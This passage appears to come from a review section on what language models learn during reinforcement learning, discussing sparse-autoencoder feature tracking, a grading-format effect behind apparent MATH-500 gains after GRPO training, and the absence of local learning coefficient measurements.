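*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a fixed sparse autoencoder to track internal features across reinforcement learning checkpoints. One analysis keeps only features whose average activation has a correlation of at least 0.8 with the reward, positive or negative, so their steady rise or fall is partly a result of this selection. Because the autoencoder uses the same set of features for every checkpoint, it can measure how strongly the model uses them but may miss new ones.

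The paper also shows that an apparent gain in ability can depend heavily on grading. After short GRPO training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model gained 13 percentage points on the harder MATH-500 when grading required a particular answer format, but only 3 points under lenient grading. Most of the improvement that carried over was therefore in how the model presented its answers. The model could learn to use a format more often by giving more weight to existing features, but neither the autoencoder nor the scores establish that the gradients stayed fixed.

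None of the studies in this section reports the local learning coefficient, which Hoogland and colleagues used to find stages in small transformers trained from scratch. Their closest substitutes are the rotation of adapter weights, movement along one direction, and the activation of autoencoder features. All three can change even when a model's gradient features stay fixed.
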